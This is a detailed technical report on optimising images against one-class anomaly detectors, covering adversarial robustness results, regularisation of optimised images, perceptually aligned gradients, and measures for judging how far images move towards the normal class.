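Ernst's bachelor's thesis at TU Dortmund, *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms by Generating Samples from Anomaly Scores* (2025), comes closer to the missing noise control. Ernst trained an autoencoder on threes, then started from random noise and took 500 gradient steps to lower the reconstruction error. The resulting images looked like well-formed threes. An autoencoder trained on fours produced fours, which were more varied, so the normal class did determine which digit appeared.

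This supports the general method more than it supports the 2018 result. An autoencoder contains a decoder, a network trained to produce images of the normal class, and lowering the reconstruction error tends to pull an image towards something the decoder can produce. Getting threes from an autoencoder is therefore less surprising than getting them from a classifier that outputs only probabilities. The same procedure also failed on colour photographs. It gave green and brown shades for frogs and blue and brown shades for aeroplanes, with no recognisable pattern in either case.

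Ernst's results for Deep SVDD were much worse. For this model he replaced gradients with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly averages pairs of images, adds small random changes and favours the images with the lowest anomaly scores. The search started from noise and still produced noise after 30,000 rounds.

He then made half of the starting images real fours. After 1,000 rounds the result was a blurry but recognisable four. As the search continued, the anomaly score kept falling and the four disappeared, until only noise was left after 250,000 rounds. The model classified that noise as normal, so a high normality score from this detector does not indicate that an image belongs to the class. Golan and El-Yaniv had hoped to establish that a high score from their own detector did.

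The search method is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the same kind of search produced clean digits from the autoencoder. However, Ernst did not tune the Deep SVDD model, so a better-trained version might do better. He also judged all the images by eye and did not test a transformation classifier.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) did the nearest equivalent with photographs in *Unsupervised Learning of Multi-level Structures for Anomaly Detection*. They trained several detectors on the horses in CIFAR-10. Starting from various images outside the class, they used gradient descent on the anomaly score to search for images that each detector rated as more normal than 95% of real test horses. An extra term pushed the images in a batch apart to make the search broader.

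Nearly all the searches reached the target, but the images differed greatly. Those from an autoencoder and from Deep SVDD looked nothing like horses. CSI, a detector that learns partly by contrasting images with transformed versions of themselves, produced some horse-like patterns. The most recognisable horses came from Dai and colleagues' own detector, which combines separate scores for patches of five sizes, from single pixels to 16 × 16 squares.

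Better detectors did not always produce better images. CSI had an AUROC of 98.7% on horses, against 92.5% for the combined patch detector, which produced the better images. A version that used only 8 × 8 patches reached 91.7%, but its images had only some horse-like patterns. Dai and colleagues judged the images by eye and were comparing their own method with its competitors, so a blind comparison would be useful. Still, the figures suggest that a good AUROC does not remove the need to inspect the images the ascent produces.

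Their performance table also includes Golan and El-Yaniv's detector, with an AUROC of 95.5% on horses, but they did not run the image search on it. CSI is the most similar of the detectors they did search, so the best available guess is that searching Golan and El-Yaniv's detector would produce partial, horse-like patterns.

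## Why can the score rise while the image looks the same?

In Dai and colleagues' searches, detectors gave high scores to images that looked nothing like horses. Optimisation can also raise the score without visibly changing the starting image. The score depends on all the pixels together, so hundreds of changes, each too small to see, can add up to a large rise.

### How small changes add up

The simplest possible score is a weighted sum of the pixels,

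s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄.

Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, pixel values range from −1 to 1, and each pixel may change by 0.03. A change of 0.03 is 1.5% of the range, or about four of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

The program raises the score most by brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, and all 784 together add about 0.235. If the program picks each direction at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical effect (one standard deviation) is then √784 × 0.0003, or about 0.008, which is 28 times smaller.

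If a zero scores 0.2 below the threshold, the aligned change raises its score above the threshold. A random change of the same size would do this only if its effect were about 24 standard deviations from the average. This is why a detector can work well despite camera noise and still fail when a change of the same size is aligned with its weights.

No single pixel affects the score much. Turning one from black to white changes it by only 0.02, so it would take twelve such flips to match the aligned change. A person would notice twelve white dots on a black background, but probably not a 1.5% change spread over the whole image.

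Clipping weakens the effect on digits because black pixels can't get darker and white ones can't get brighter. If an image is entirely black and white, and the weights' signs are unrelated to the picture, clipping removes about half the gain and leaves roughly 0.12. Photographs lose less because they have more intermediate values. They also have more inputs to change, and the ratio between the aligned and the random effect is the square root of the number of inputs. It rises from 28 for an MNIST digit to 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 inputs.

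For small changes to an image, the change in a neural network's score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel changes, with the gradient's entries as the weights. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the largest possible rise in the score is roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum can be large even when every entry is tiny, because an image has many pixels.

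### Gradient ascent with a size limit

Projected gradient ascent is the loop from the start of the report with a limit on the total change. In its most common form, one step is

x ← Π[x + α · sign(∇s(x))],

where α is the step size and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. The projection Π then takes any pixel that has moved more than ε from its starting value and resets it to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 0.03, a pixel that began at −0.50 stays between −0.53 and −0.47 however many steps the program takes. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, also write out a version that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so that a few pixels may move a long way if the rest hardly move.

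Taking the sign also removes the slowdown that softmax saturation causes with transformation classifiers. The sign of a tiny gradient is still +1 or −1, so signed updates keep their full step size unless the gradient is exactly zero.

Papers usually call the method PGD (projected gradient descent) and give ε as a fraction of 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight grey levels, about 3% of the range. The pixels in the linear example span a range of 2, so the 0.03 there is equivalent to about 4/255.

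### How one-class detectors fare

To measure robustness, researchers run this loop on the test images and recompute the AUROC. They usually both raise the normality scores of anomalies and lower those of normal images, so the AUROC can fall far below 50%. At 0%, every anomaly has a higher normality score than every normal image.

In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) tested Deep SVDD, CSI and other detectors on CIFAR-10, with each class in turn as the normal one. They trained their own detector, COBRA, on perturbed images, using normal images and heavily distorted copies as stand-in anomalies.

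In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) create stand-in anomalies by using a diffusion model to turn normal images into related but different objects. They then train a classifier on perturbed versions of both the normal images and the anomalies. The method needs a text label for the normal class and a pretrained image generator, so it uses much more information than a model trained on normal images alone.

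The third set of results concerns detectors that are given only a few normal images. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, used MVTec-AD, a dataset of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. Their detector takes features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network whose weights stay fixed, and compares each patch of a test image with the most similar patch in a few normal images (four, for example). The distance to the nearest patch has a noisy gradient, so they trained a small network to predict that distance and followed the network's gradient instead.

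| Detector | Test data | Limit per pixel | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 64.8% | 8.7% | 16.6% |
| CSI | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 94.3% | 10.6% | 3.3% |
| COBRA | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 83.7% | 62.3% | 65.9% |
| RODEO | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.4% | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Four normal images, no defence | MVTec-AD | 8/255 | 97.5% | 25.8% | not given |
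| Four normal images, with defence | MVTec-AD | 8/255 | 97.7% | 76.2% | 67.1% |

PGD ran for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MVTec-AD. The second attack on CIFAR-10 is AutoAttack, which combines several methods. For Deep SVDD and CSI, the paper's table lists AutoAttack, but the text beside it refers to a variant, Adaptive AutoAttack. The second attack on MVTec-AD accounts for the defence. This defence shifts the image by a few pixels several times, takes the median of the results and cleans up the features.

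An attack shows only that a detector is at least as fragile as measured, since a better search might find worse images. The lower figure in each row is therefore the better estimate. That figure comes from PGD for Deep SVDD and from the second attack for CSI, so the two attacks rank the two detectors' fragility differently.

COBRA appears to score only slightly below RODEO, but RODEO was tested against changes twice as large. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues trained COBRA against changes of up to 4/255. When they tested it against changes of up to 8/255, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 47.4%.

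They also trained COBRA without perturbed images and kept everything else the same. Its AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose to 94.3%, but under attack it fell to 1.7%. Most of COBRA's robustness must therefore come from the perturbed training images. One of their MNIST figures for COBRA looks wrong, because they report 92.8% on unaltered images and 96.4% under attack. A successful attack cannot improve the ranking, so either the attack failed or one of the numbers is a misprint.

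Industrial detectors can fail under even smaller changes. Cao and colleagues tested five on photographs of toothbrushes, where their AUROC initially ranged from 85.3% to 100%. With changes limited to 2/255, less than 1% of the pixel range, all five fell to 0%. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues tested PatchCore, a widely used industrial detector, at the same limit on all 15 MVTec-AD categories, and its average AUROC fell from 99.1% to 7.2%.

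Some methods limit the score's sensitivity by design. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that its score for tabular data is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning it changes by at most a constant L times the distance the input moves. How much this helps depends on L. The linear score above is also Lipschitz-continuous, with L = 0.28. Its aligned change has a Euclidean length of 0.84, so the bound permits a rise of about 0.235 (0.28 × 0.84), and the score rises by that full amount. OCSDF, an image detector built from networks with L = 1, did better under PGD than ordinary detectors but still fell from 58.7% to 31.3% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255.

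### Raising anomalies' scores is only half of the attack

The goal of the zero-to-three experiment was to raise an anomaly's score. Most of the AUROCs above come from both raising anomalies' scores and lowering those of normal images, which can make the AUROC look much worse than either change alone.

The five images from the AUROC example at the start of the report show how changing the scores can lower the AUROC. The normal images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the anomalies score 0.6 and 0.3, and the AUROC is 5/6. If an attack raises both anomaly scores by 0.25, the AUROC falls to 1/2. Lowering the three normal scores by 0.25 also gives 1/2. Doing both leaves only one of the six pairs correctly ordered, for an AUROC of 1/6, or about 0.17.

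Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, measured the two halves separately. They trained an autoencoder on one class at a time and scored images by reconstruction error. These are their results without any defence:

| Images altered | MNIST, limit 25/255 | Fashion-MNIST, limit 16/255 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
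| Anomalies only | 93.9% | 78.8% | 33.2% |
| Normal images only | 16.7% | 28.4% | 11.1% |
| Both | 5.1% | 8.8% | 3.4% |

On digits, nearly all of the collapse comes from altering the normal images. Altering the anomalies to raise their scores lowers performance by only 2.5 points, even though each pixel can change by almost 10% of its range. The anomalies' scores may well have risen, but rarely by enough to exceed those of normal digits. On CIFAR-10, altering the anomalies lowers performance substantially even with a smaller limit, though the autoencoder was barely better than chance before the images were altered.

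The imbalance probably arises because reconstruction errors are easier to create than to remove. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1, the attack can change each by at most 0.1, and the reconstruction stays the same. If the reconstruction misses a stroke in an anomaly, a pixel there might be wrong by 0.9, and the attack can reduce this only to 0.8. In a normal digit, a pixel that was wrong by 0.02 can become wrong by 0.12, six times as much. In practice the reconstruction also changes, and Lo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

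Their results also show that a defence can help against one half of the attack and hurt against the other. When they trained the autoencoder on perturbed normal digits, its AUROC rose from 5.1% to 35.7% against the combined attack but fell from 93.9% to 75.3% against altered anomalies alone. They attribute the drop to the model overfitting to perturbed normal images, the only perturbed images it was trained on. COBRA and RODEO also perturb stand-in anomalies during training, which might avoid the problem, but the scores in the first table combine both halves of the attack, so they don't show whether it does.

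The few-shot results are even harder to separate. In an image with a defect, the attack that Khan and Krawczyk used makes the defective patches look more normal to the detector and the intact patches less normal, partly to make the detector locate the defect in the wrong place. Because the image's anomaly score is the average of its highest 1% of patch scores, making intact patches look less normal can offset the effect of making defective ones look more normal. The fall to 25.8% therefore does not measure how far someone could raise a defective product's normality score.

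None of these comparisons includes Golan and El-Yaniv's detector. The figures for CSI, the most similar method here, come from attacks on both kinds of image.

### Why did the zeros change visibly?

The zeros took on the shape of threes during the ascent. This may be surprising if small changes can raise a score so much, because the zeros could then have scored higher while still looking like zeros.

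The size of the allowed change is certainly part of the explanation. The largest limit in the tests above is about 10% of the pixel range. Golan and El-Yaniv mention no limit, and their result rules out a tight one, because opening the left side of a zero takes some pixels most of the way from white to black.

The 200 steps allowed the image to change, but they alone can't explain why the change was visible, since PGD can take 1,000 steps without visibly altering a picture. Lo and colleagues found that raising the limit on how much an image could change made an attack much stronger, while adding steps under a fixed limit made little difference.

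The absence of a limit also doesn't explain why the zeros became threes, because ascent without a limit often produces meaningless patterns, as Nguyen and colleagues warned. The remaining explanations are conjecture.

The images may have been too simple for the score to rise easily without a visible change. The autoencoder results fit this idea, because attempts to raise anomalies' scores within the limit had little effect on digits and more on photographs. But simple images do not protect every detector. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues reduced the AUROC of Deep SVDD on MNIST from 94.8% to 8.2% by altering both normal and anomalous images by up to 4/255.

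The small number of transformations may also have mattered, though it is hard to say in which direction. With fewer transformed copies, the gradients on the image conflict less, and an overall property such as the side on which a digit opens might be enough to tell the copies apart. But a larger set would average the gradient over more copies, which could cancel fine patterns that help with only one of them. Repeating the experiment with 2, 8 and 72 transformations would show which effect is stronger.

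Because the softmax saturates, plain gradient ascent nearly stops once the score is close to 1. If an invisible change had been enough to bring the zeros' scores that high, the images would have nearly stopped changing while they still looked like zeros. They kept changing, so perhaps no invisible change along the optimisation path was enough. But the first steps may have been large enough to skip over such a change, or the optimiser may have rescaled weak gradients, as Adam does. Saving the score and the image at every step would help distinguish these explanations. If the score passed the threshold while the image still looked like a zero, the detector would have accepted it before any three appeared.

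### The same rise from two different models

The linear score can rise by the same amount whether or not its weights resemble a three. In one version, the weight is 0.01 wherever a typical three has ink and −0.01 everywhere else, so the model contains a template of a three. In another, the weights have the same size but random signs. Ignoring clipping, changing each pixel by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign raises either score by 0.235, and neither image looks any different.

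The change to the first image brightens the places where a three has ink and darkens the rest, which adds a very faint three. Because the image looks the same, someone might wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing about threes. The second image has gained only faint static, so its higher score doesn't mean that it has become more like a three.

Subtracting the starting image from the final one and multiplying the difference by about 30 would reveal a three for the first model and static for the second. Continuing the ascent without a limit would also tell the models apart, because the three or the static would eventually become visible in the image itself.

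A real network is harder to judge than a single template. If the magnified difference image showed a three, that would be good evidence that the network had learned something about that shape. Static would be weaker evidence that it had learned nothing about the shape, because the network might respond both to the shape and to fine patterns that people cannot read, and those patterns could hide the shape.

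## What makes optimised images easier to read, and at what cost?

The two usual ways to remove the static are to constrain the image during the ascent and to train a model whose gradients contain less of it. Both can turn an unreadable result into a recognisable object, but they also make it harder to tell what the original model had learned.

### Constraining the image

Most constraints enter the ascent as a penalty, R(x), which is large for unwanted kinds of image. Instead of raising s(x) alone, the program raises

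s(x) − λR(x),

where the constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is plain gradient ascent.

The simplest penalty is the squared norm, the sum of the squared pixel values. It pulls every pixel towards zero, which removes extreme values. It ignores pixel positions, so it doesn't specifically reduce static. On digits scaled from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey, so the penalty would also pull the background towards grey, although real digits share a black one.

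A total variation penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for speckle. It is small for a clean edge, because a rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum whether it takes one pixel or ten. Blurring the image after each step also removes speckle, but it softens edges. Nguyen and colleagues describe a variant that blurs the gradient instead of the image.

Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps weakens static that raises the score only when it lines up with particular pixels. The patterns that build up are those that still raise the score after the image moves. This needs care with a transformation classifier, because the score depends on the classifier distinguishing shifts and rotations. Small random shifts would blur that distinction a little, while random quarter turns would require the image to look upright in every orientation.

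One can also limit the image's frequencies. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the image as a sum of waves and adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, which they say suppresses fine noise. This change can't suppress noise on its own, because a plain gradient step on the wave strengths changes the image in exactly the same direction as a step on the pixels. The smoother results must come from something else, such as the random shifts and rotations they also apply, or an optimiser that rescales each wave separately. A stricter method, which they credit to Fel and colleagues (2023), fixes the strength of every frequency at its value in natural images and optimises only the positions of the waves.

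All of these act on local texture. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for "bell pepper" may still show several pieces of pepper scattered about. The image alone can't show whether the network has learned only the parts, or whether it has learned the whole pepper but adding another piece is easier with pixel-by-pixel ascent.

### What happens as λ grows

Suppose the score is −‖x − t‖², where t is the highest-scoring image and contains a broad shape, some strokes and a fine checkerboard. Let R(x) be the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which is similar to total variation and makes the best image easy to calculate. The image that maximises the score minus λR(x) contains every wave in t, with its amplitude multiplied by 1/(1 + λμ), where μ is larger for faster variation. If the image wraps round at its edges, μ is 0.05 for stripes that repeat every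 28 pixels, 0.59 for stripes that repeat every 8, and 8 for a single-pixel checkerboard.

| λ | Broad shape (28 pixels) | Strokes (8 pixels) | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 94% | 56% |
| 1 | 95% | 63% | 11% |
| 10 | 67% | 15% | 1% |
| 100 | 17% | 2% | 0.1% |

At λ = 1 most of the checkerboard has gone and the rest of the picture is still clear. At λ = 10 the strokes have nearly gone too, and at λ = 100 the picture is close to uniform grey. The model's score falls throughout, since t was the image it scored highest. Publishing only the picture at λ = 1 leaves out most of a pattern that the model responds to. Zhu and Cangelosi note that fine patterns people don't recognise can help networks generalise well, so the missing pattern may matter to the model's performance.

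### Can a constraint supply the shape of a three?

The opposite worry is that the constraint adds structure the model never learned. The natural reply is that a blur or smoothness penalty contains no information about the shape of a three, so if a three appears, its shape must come from another source.

The reply is exactly right in the example above, because the penalty multiplies each part of t by a number between 0 and 1 and can't add a part that t lacks. Results from real networks also support it. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same procedure to different outputs of the same networks and got red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly" and clustered yellow-green shapes for "pineapple". The constraint was the same each time, so it can't explain those differences.

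The reply fails when the constraint carries information about the class. Some of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues survey start from the average of real training images, or push small patches towards the colours of real ones. With threes as the normal class, starting from an average three would supply most of the digit's shape before the first optimisation step. Frequency strengths measured on training threes would supply less information about the class, but still some. A constraint that limits the image to what a trained image generator can produce can supply whole objects.

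A constraint that contains no information about threes can still supply features that threes share with many other shapes. Smoothness favours clean strokes over isolated specks, and some methods also concentrate changes near the centre of the image. A few clean, centred strokes already look partly like a digit. If a model's score depends only on whether the figure opens to the left, the rest of the three could come from the constraint and from a zero used as the starting image.

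This matters most when many images can get the same score, as with Deep SVDD, where 32 features cannot determine 784 pixels. A penalty then selects the smoothest of the tied images, so its smoothness is not evidence about the model.

The choice of λ can also introduce information about the class. If a researcher tries ten values and keeps the one whose images look most like threes, the researcher's knowledge of threes has helped to select the result. It would be safer to choose λ using a model of another digit, then use it unchanged for threes and report the score without the penalty. The control with a model trained on sixes would also help, as long as the settings stay the same.

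### Training a robust classifier instead

In 2019 a group at MIT showed that some classifiers need hardly any of this. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the worst version that a search can find within a small distance. The weights minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y) over the permitted changes δ,

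where L is the loss and y the correct label. An invisible change can no longer alter the loss much, so the classifier has to rely on features that take a larger change to remove.

They then raised one class score at a time by projected gradient ascent, with a limit on the total change but no smoothness penalty or blur. When they started from randomly selected photographs, the images came to resemble the target class. To generate images from scratch, they drew starting images from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the target class. These starting images already contain the rough colours and layout of the class, so the conversions from other photographs are better evidence about the classifier.

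Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average output over noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + ε), with ε drawn from Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image tends to cancel any invisible pattern that works only at one exact setting of the pixels. In practice, each gradient was estimated from 20 noisy copies. The total change allowed to ImageNet photographs, with pixels from 0 to 1, had length 40, which at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 is a typical change of about 0.1 per colour value. With this allowance, an ordinary network produced only a grainier version of the original photograph, while the smoothed network and an adversarially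 trained one both produced features of the target class.

With a smoothing level of σ = 0.25, the ascent tended to scatter features of the class over the picture, while with σ = 1 it tended to produce a single object. More smoothing also lowers accuracy. The images still had weak global structure, and one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. Kaur and colleagues had trained the underlying network on noisy images, so their main comparison with an ordinary network changes both the training and the averaging.

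Researchers call the property "perceptually aligned gradients". The term covers both single gradients that highlight parts of an object people find relevant and long runs of gradient ascent that produce a recognisable picture.

### Why would robustness make gradients readable?

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed an explanation based on the data manifold. An image of a handwritten three has 784 pixels, but people vary it in only a few ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the size of each curve. The manifold is the set of images that these variations can produce. A small change in slant moves an image along the manifold, while random speckle moves it off, to an image that nobody would write.

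At any image on the manifold, the gradient splits into a part along the manifold, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. If one adds weak, independent noise to every pixel, the part of the noise that leaves the manifold accounts for a share

‖g_off‖² / (‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²)

of the average squared change in the output. If g_on has length 3 and g_off length 1, that share is 1/10. The same fraction measures how far the gradient points away from the manifold. A model that responds little to changes off the manifold, relative to changes along it, therefore has a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold, and following it produces changes that look like natural variation. For weak noise this is a theorem.

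Whether robust training produces such models is a separate question, and the evidence that it does is mainly experimental. Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. It doesn't need sensitivity off the manifold, where there are no training images, so sensitivity there should fall first.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training, using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. They measured readability by using a network that approximates human perception to judge how similar the classifier's gradients were to a diffusion model's. Readability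 peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous account of why robust training has this effect, and that the diffusion model is a stand-in for the ideal classifier.

They also argue that the best possible classifier's gradients lie on a narrower "signal" manifold, made of the parts of the image that carry information about the label. In a test, they added a letter A to MNIST digits as a distraction. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the A than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger for the robust network.

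### How far the finding goes

Later work mostly builds on this account. A 1-Lipschitz network's output changes by no more than its input image does. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that when such a network is trained with a suitable loss, its gradients point towards the nearest real example of another class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to measure distances between images while it searches for counterfactuals. These networks, which have learned from a thousand classes of photograph, then constrain the search.

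*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) links robustness to the privacy risk from model inversion, an attack that reconstructs private training data, such as faces, from a model. In the paper, more robust models generally had more recognisable structure in the gradients that the attack follows, and robustness also predicted how much the attack could reconstruct. If the normal class consists of medical scans of a few patients, readable optimised images may leak those patients' data.

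The most serious qualification comes from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). They started from random noise and ran projected gradient ascent until a classifier gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times to sample the images the classifier accepts as that class, then measured how many directions the sample varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted lower-dimensional sets of images. But even the most robust accepted vastly more images than people would, and only the few classes with the smallest sets showed signs of matching human perception.

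This is compatible with the readable images of 2019. Santurkar and colleagues started from photographs or from random draws from a Gaussian fitted to the class, whereas Salvatore and colleagues started from noise unrelated to any class and stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. That threshold was also higher than the 60–70% that robust networks typically give real CIFAR-10 test images. A robust classifier can therefore give equally high confidence to readable images near real photographs and to unreadable ones elsewhere.

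A second classifier is also an unreliable check on the results. On ImageNet, the images from Santurkar and colleagues scored higher than those from BigGAN, a dedicated image generator, on a measure that rewards confident labels from a separate network (259 against 233). They did much worse on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. Optimised images could likewise fool a digit classifier used to check whether a zero has become a three.

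### Whose features do the images show?

Robust training produces a model with different weights. The robust ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to make their pictures was right only 45% of the time. An engineer who gets unreadable images from an ordinary deployed detector could train a robust copy and show its images instead, but the two models may well use different features, since robust training is meant to stop the model from using some of them. The copy's images are direct evidence about the deployed model only if the engineer deploys the copy too.

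The ordinary model's gradients are also open to question. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The simplest way is to add the same function g(x) to every raw class score. The softmax cancels it, so the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each raw score gains ∇g(x), which could form any pattern. This particular change does not affect Golan and El-Yaniv's scores, which use probabilities, but it would affect a detector that used raw scores.

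### Does this carry over to one-class detectors?

Srinivas and colleagues' explanation does not apply directly to one-class models. It concerns gradients at images on the data manifold, and a zero is not on the manifold for a model trained only on threes. Their definition of the signal also requires labels. With a single class, no part of the image carries information about the label, so by that definition there is no signal. A transformation classifier has labels, but they are transformations, so the signal would be whatever reveals which rotation or shift was applied to a three.

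Santurkar and colleagues warn that a robust classifier may learn little about the objects and rely on the background if the task is too simple, as happened with one of their classifiers for horses and zebras. Telling two or three transformations of a digit apart may also be too simple.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test. Its detector, OCSDF, is robust by construction. The score is meant to equal the distance from an image to the boundary of the normal class, positive inside and negative outside. If the score were exact, its gradient at any anomaly would point at the nearest normal image, which is the ideal direction for pixel-space gradient ascent.

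Béthune and colleagues trained one model per MNIST digit, then optimised images from random noise, taking 64 steps towards the average score of the training images with no smoothness penalty. They report that some of the images in a random selection were recognisable digits of the normal class. The poor ones tended to come from digits on which the detector also had a low AUROC. Sometimes the optimisation produced a digit from a class the model had never seen. They suggest that most digits combine a small set of elementary features.

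Those unseen digits are the most informative part of the result. The images were readable, and the model had learned something about pen strokes, but maximising the normality score had produced an anomaly. Robustness made the images clearer but did not make them specific to the normal class.

Béthune and colleagues did not compare these images with ones from an ordinary network trained in the same way, so it is unclear how much robustness contributed to their readability. Their training also generates counterexamples by following the gradient from noise and teaches the model to give them low scores, which directly removes many unreadable high-scoring images. If the code follows the printed formula, each step closes only 1/64 of the remaining gap to the target score, leaving about 37% of the gap at the end. Some of the final images may therefore still score well below a typical training digit.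 The detector barely works on photographs (its AUROC for cats against dogs was only about 55%), so it offers no test there.

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each class. Each learned to accept unaltered images of its own class and to reject images of the other classes, even after an attack had raised their scores. Yin and colleagues claim that people can understand the inputs these detectors accept with confidence, and that ordinary adversarial training does not achieve this. But each detector was trained on real examples of every other class, so the method is closer to outlier exposure than to a model trained only on threes.

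The multi-class finding has some support for one-class digit models but, it seems, none yet for one-class models of photographs. A fair test would be to train two transformation classifiers on the same threes, one of them adversarially, and run the same unpenalised ascent on the same zeros. If only the adversarially trained classifier produced threes, the finding would hold for one-class digit models, and it would be harder to explain why Golan and El-Yaniv got threes from what seems to have been an ordinary classifier. If both produced threes, digits are probably simple enough that robustness hardly matters, and the experiment would need repeating on photographs.

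## How far can images from other classes be moved towards the normal class?

People usually judge optimised images by eye, for example by deciding whether an altered zero resembles a three. Measurements would allow fairer comparisons, but "closer to normal" can mean at least five things, and an image can score well on some of them and badly on others.

### Five measures that can disagree

The gain in the model's own score, s(x′) − s(x), where x is the starting image and x′ is the result, is the only one of the five measures that plain gradient ascent directly improves. For a whole set of results, one can recompute the AUROC with the altered images in place of the anomalies. An AUROC of 50% means the altered images score about as highly as normal ones.

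The size of the pixel change, ‖x′ − x‖, is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Moving a thin-stroked digit three pixels sideways changes nearly all its ink pixels, but it still looks like the same digit. Some papers therefore use LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two images.

A separate classifier can say which class the result belongs to, though optimised images may fool it as well.

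Distance to real normal images is a measure of realism. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) averages the distance over a sample of them, because the nearest one may itself be an outlier.

The optimised image can also be judged by how much of the starting image it keeps, such as a zero's slant and stroke thickness. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), any image that changes the classification counts as a counterfactual in principle, but its quality depends on how similar it is to the original. There is no standard measure of how much is kept, and the size of the pixel change is only a rough substitute.

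In the following invented example, threes are the normal class and the detector's threshold is 0.80. The starting image is a zero that scores 0.30, and its Euclidean distance to the nearest real three is 20.

| Result | Score | Average pixel change | Separate classifier | Distance to nearest real three | What survives of the zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint static added | 0.97 | 0.03 | zero | 20 | everything visible |
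| Left side opened, middle pulled in | 0.88 | 0.15 | three | 12 | slant, thickness, outer curve |
| Replaced by the nearest training three | 0.95 | 0.30 | three | 0 | nothing |
| Replaced by a huge, bold three | 0.99 | 0.50 | three | 24 | nothing |

All four results pass the threshold. The opened zero would be the most useful counterfactual, because it shows what had to change and leaves the rest unchanged. However, it has the lowest score and is neither the smallest change nor the closest to a real three. The huge three has the highest score but is further from real threes than the original zero was.

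### Staying close to the starting image

The published method most like the digit optimisation comes from Dehaene, Frigo and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative energy-based projection on a normal data manifold for anomaly localization*. They trained autoencoders on images of flawless industrial products and wanted to find the defects in faulty ones. Starting from a faulty image x₀, the program takes gradient steps on the pixels to lower

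E(x) = L(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖₁,

where L(x) is the reconstruction error and the second term adds up the absolute pixel changes, weighted by λ.

Penalising absolute changes discourages static more than penalising squared changes would. Suppose that changing one pixel by a small amount t lowers the error by gt. The absolute penalty adds λt, so the change lowers the sum of the error and the penalty only if g is greater than λ. A squared penalty would add λt², which is negligible for small t, so it would do little to stop the tiny scattered changes that make up static. In the earlier example of a linear score with 784 weights of ±0.01, an absolute penalty with Dehaene and colleagues' λ of 0.05 would make every change increase the sum. A real network can have larger gradients, so the penalty doesn't rule out static altogether.

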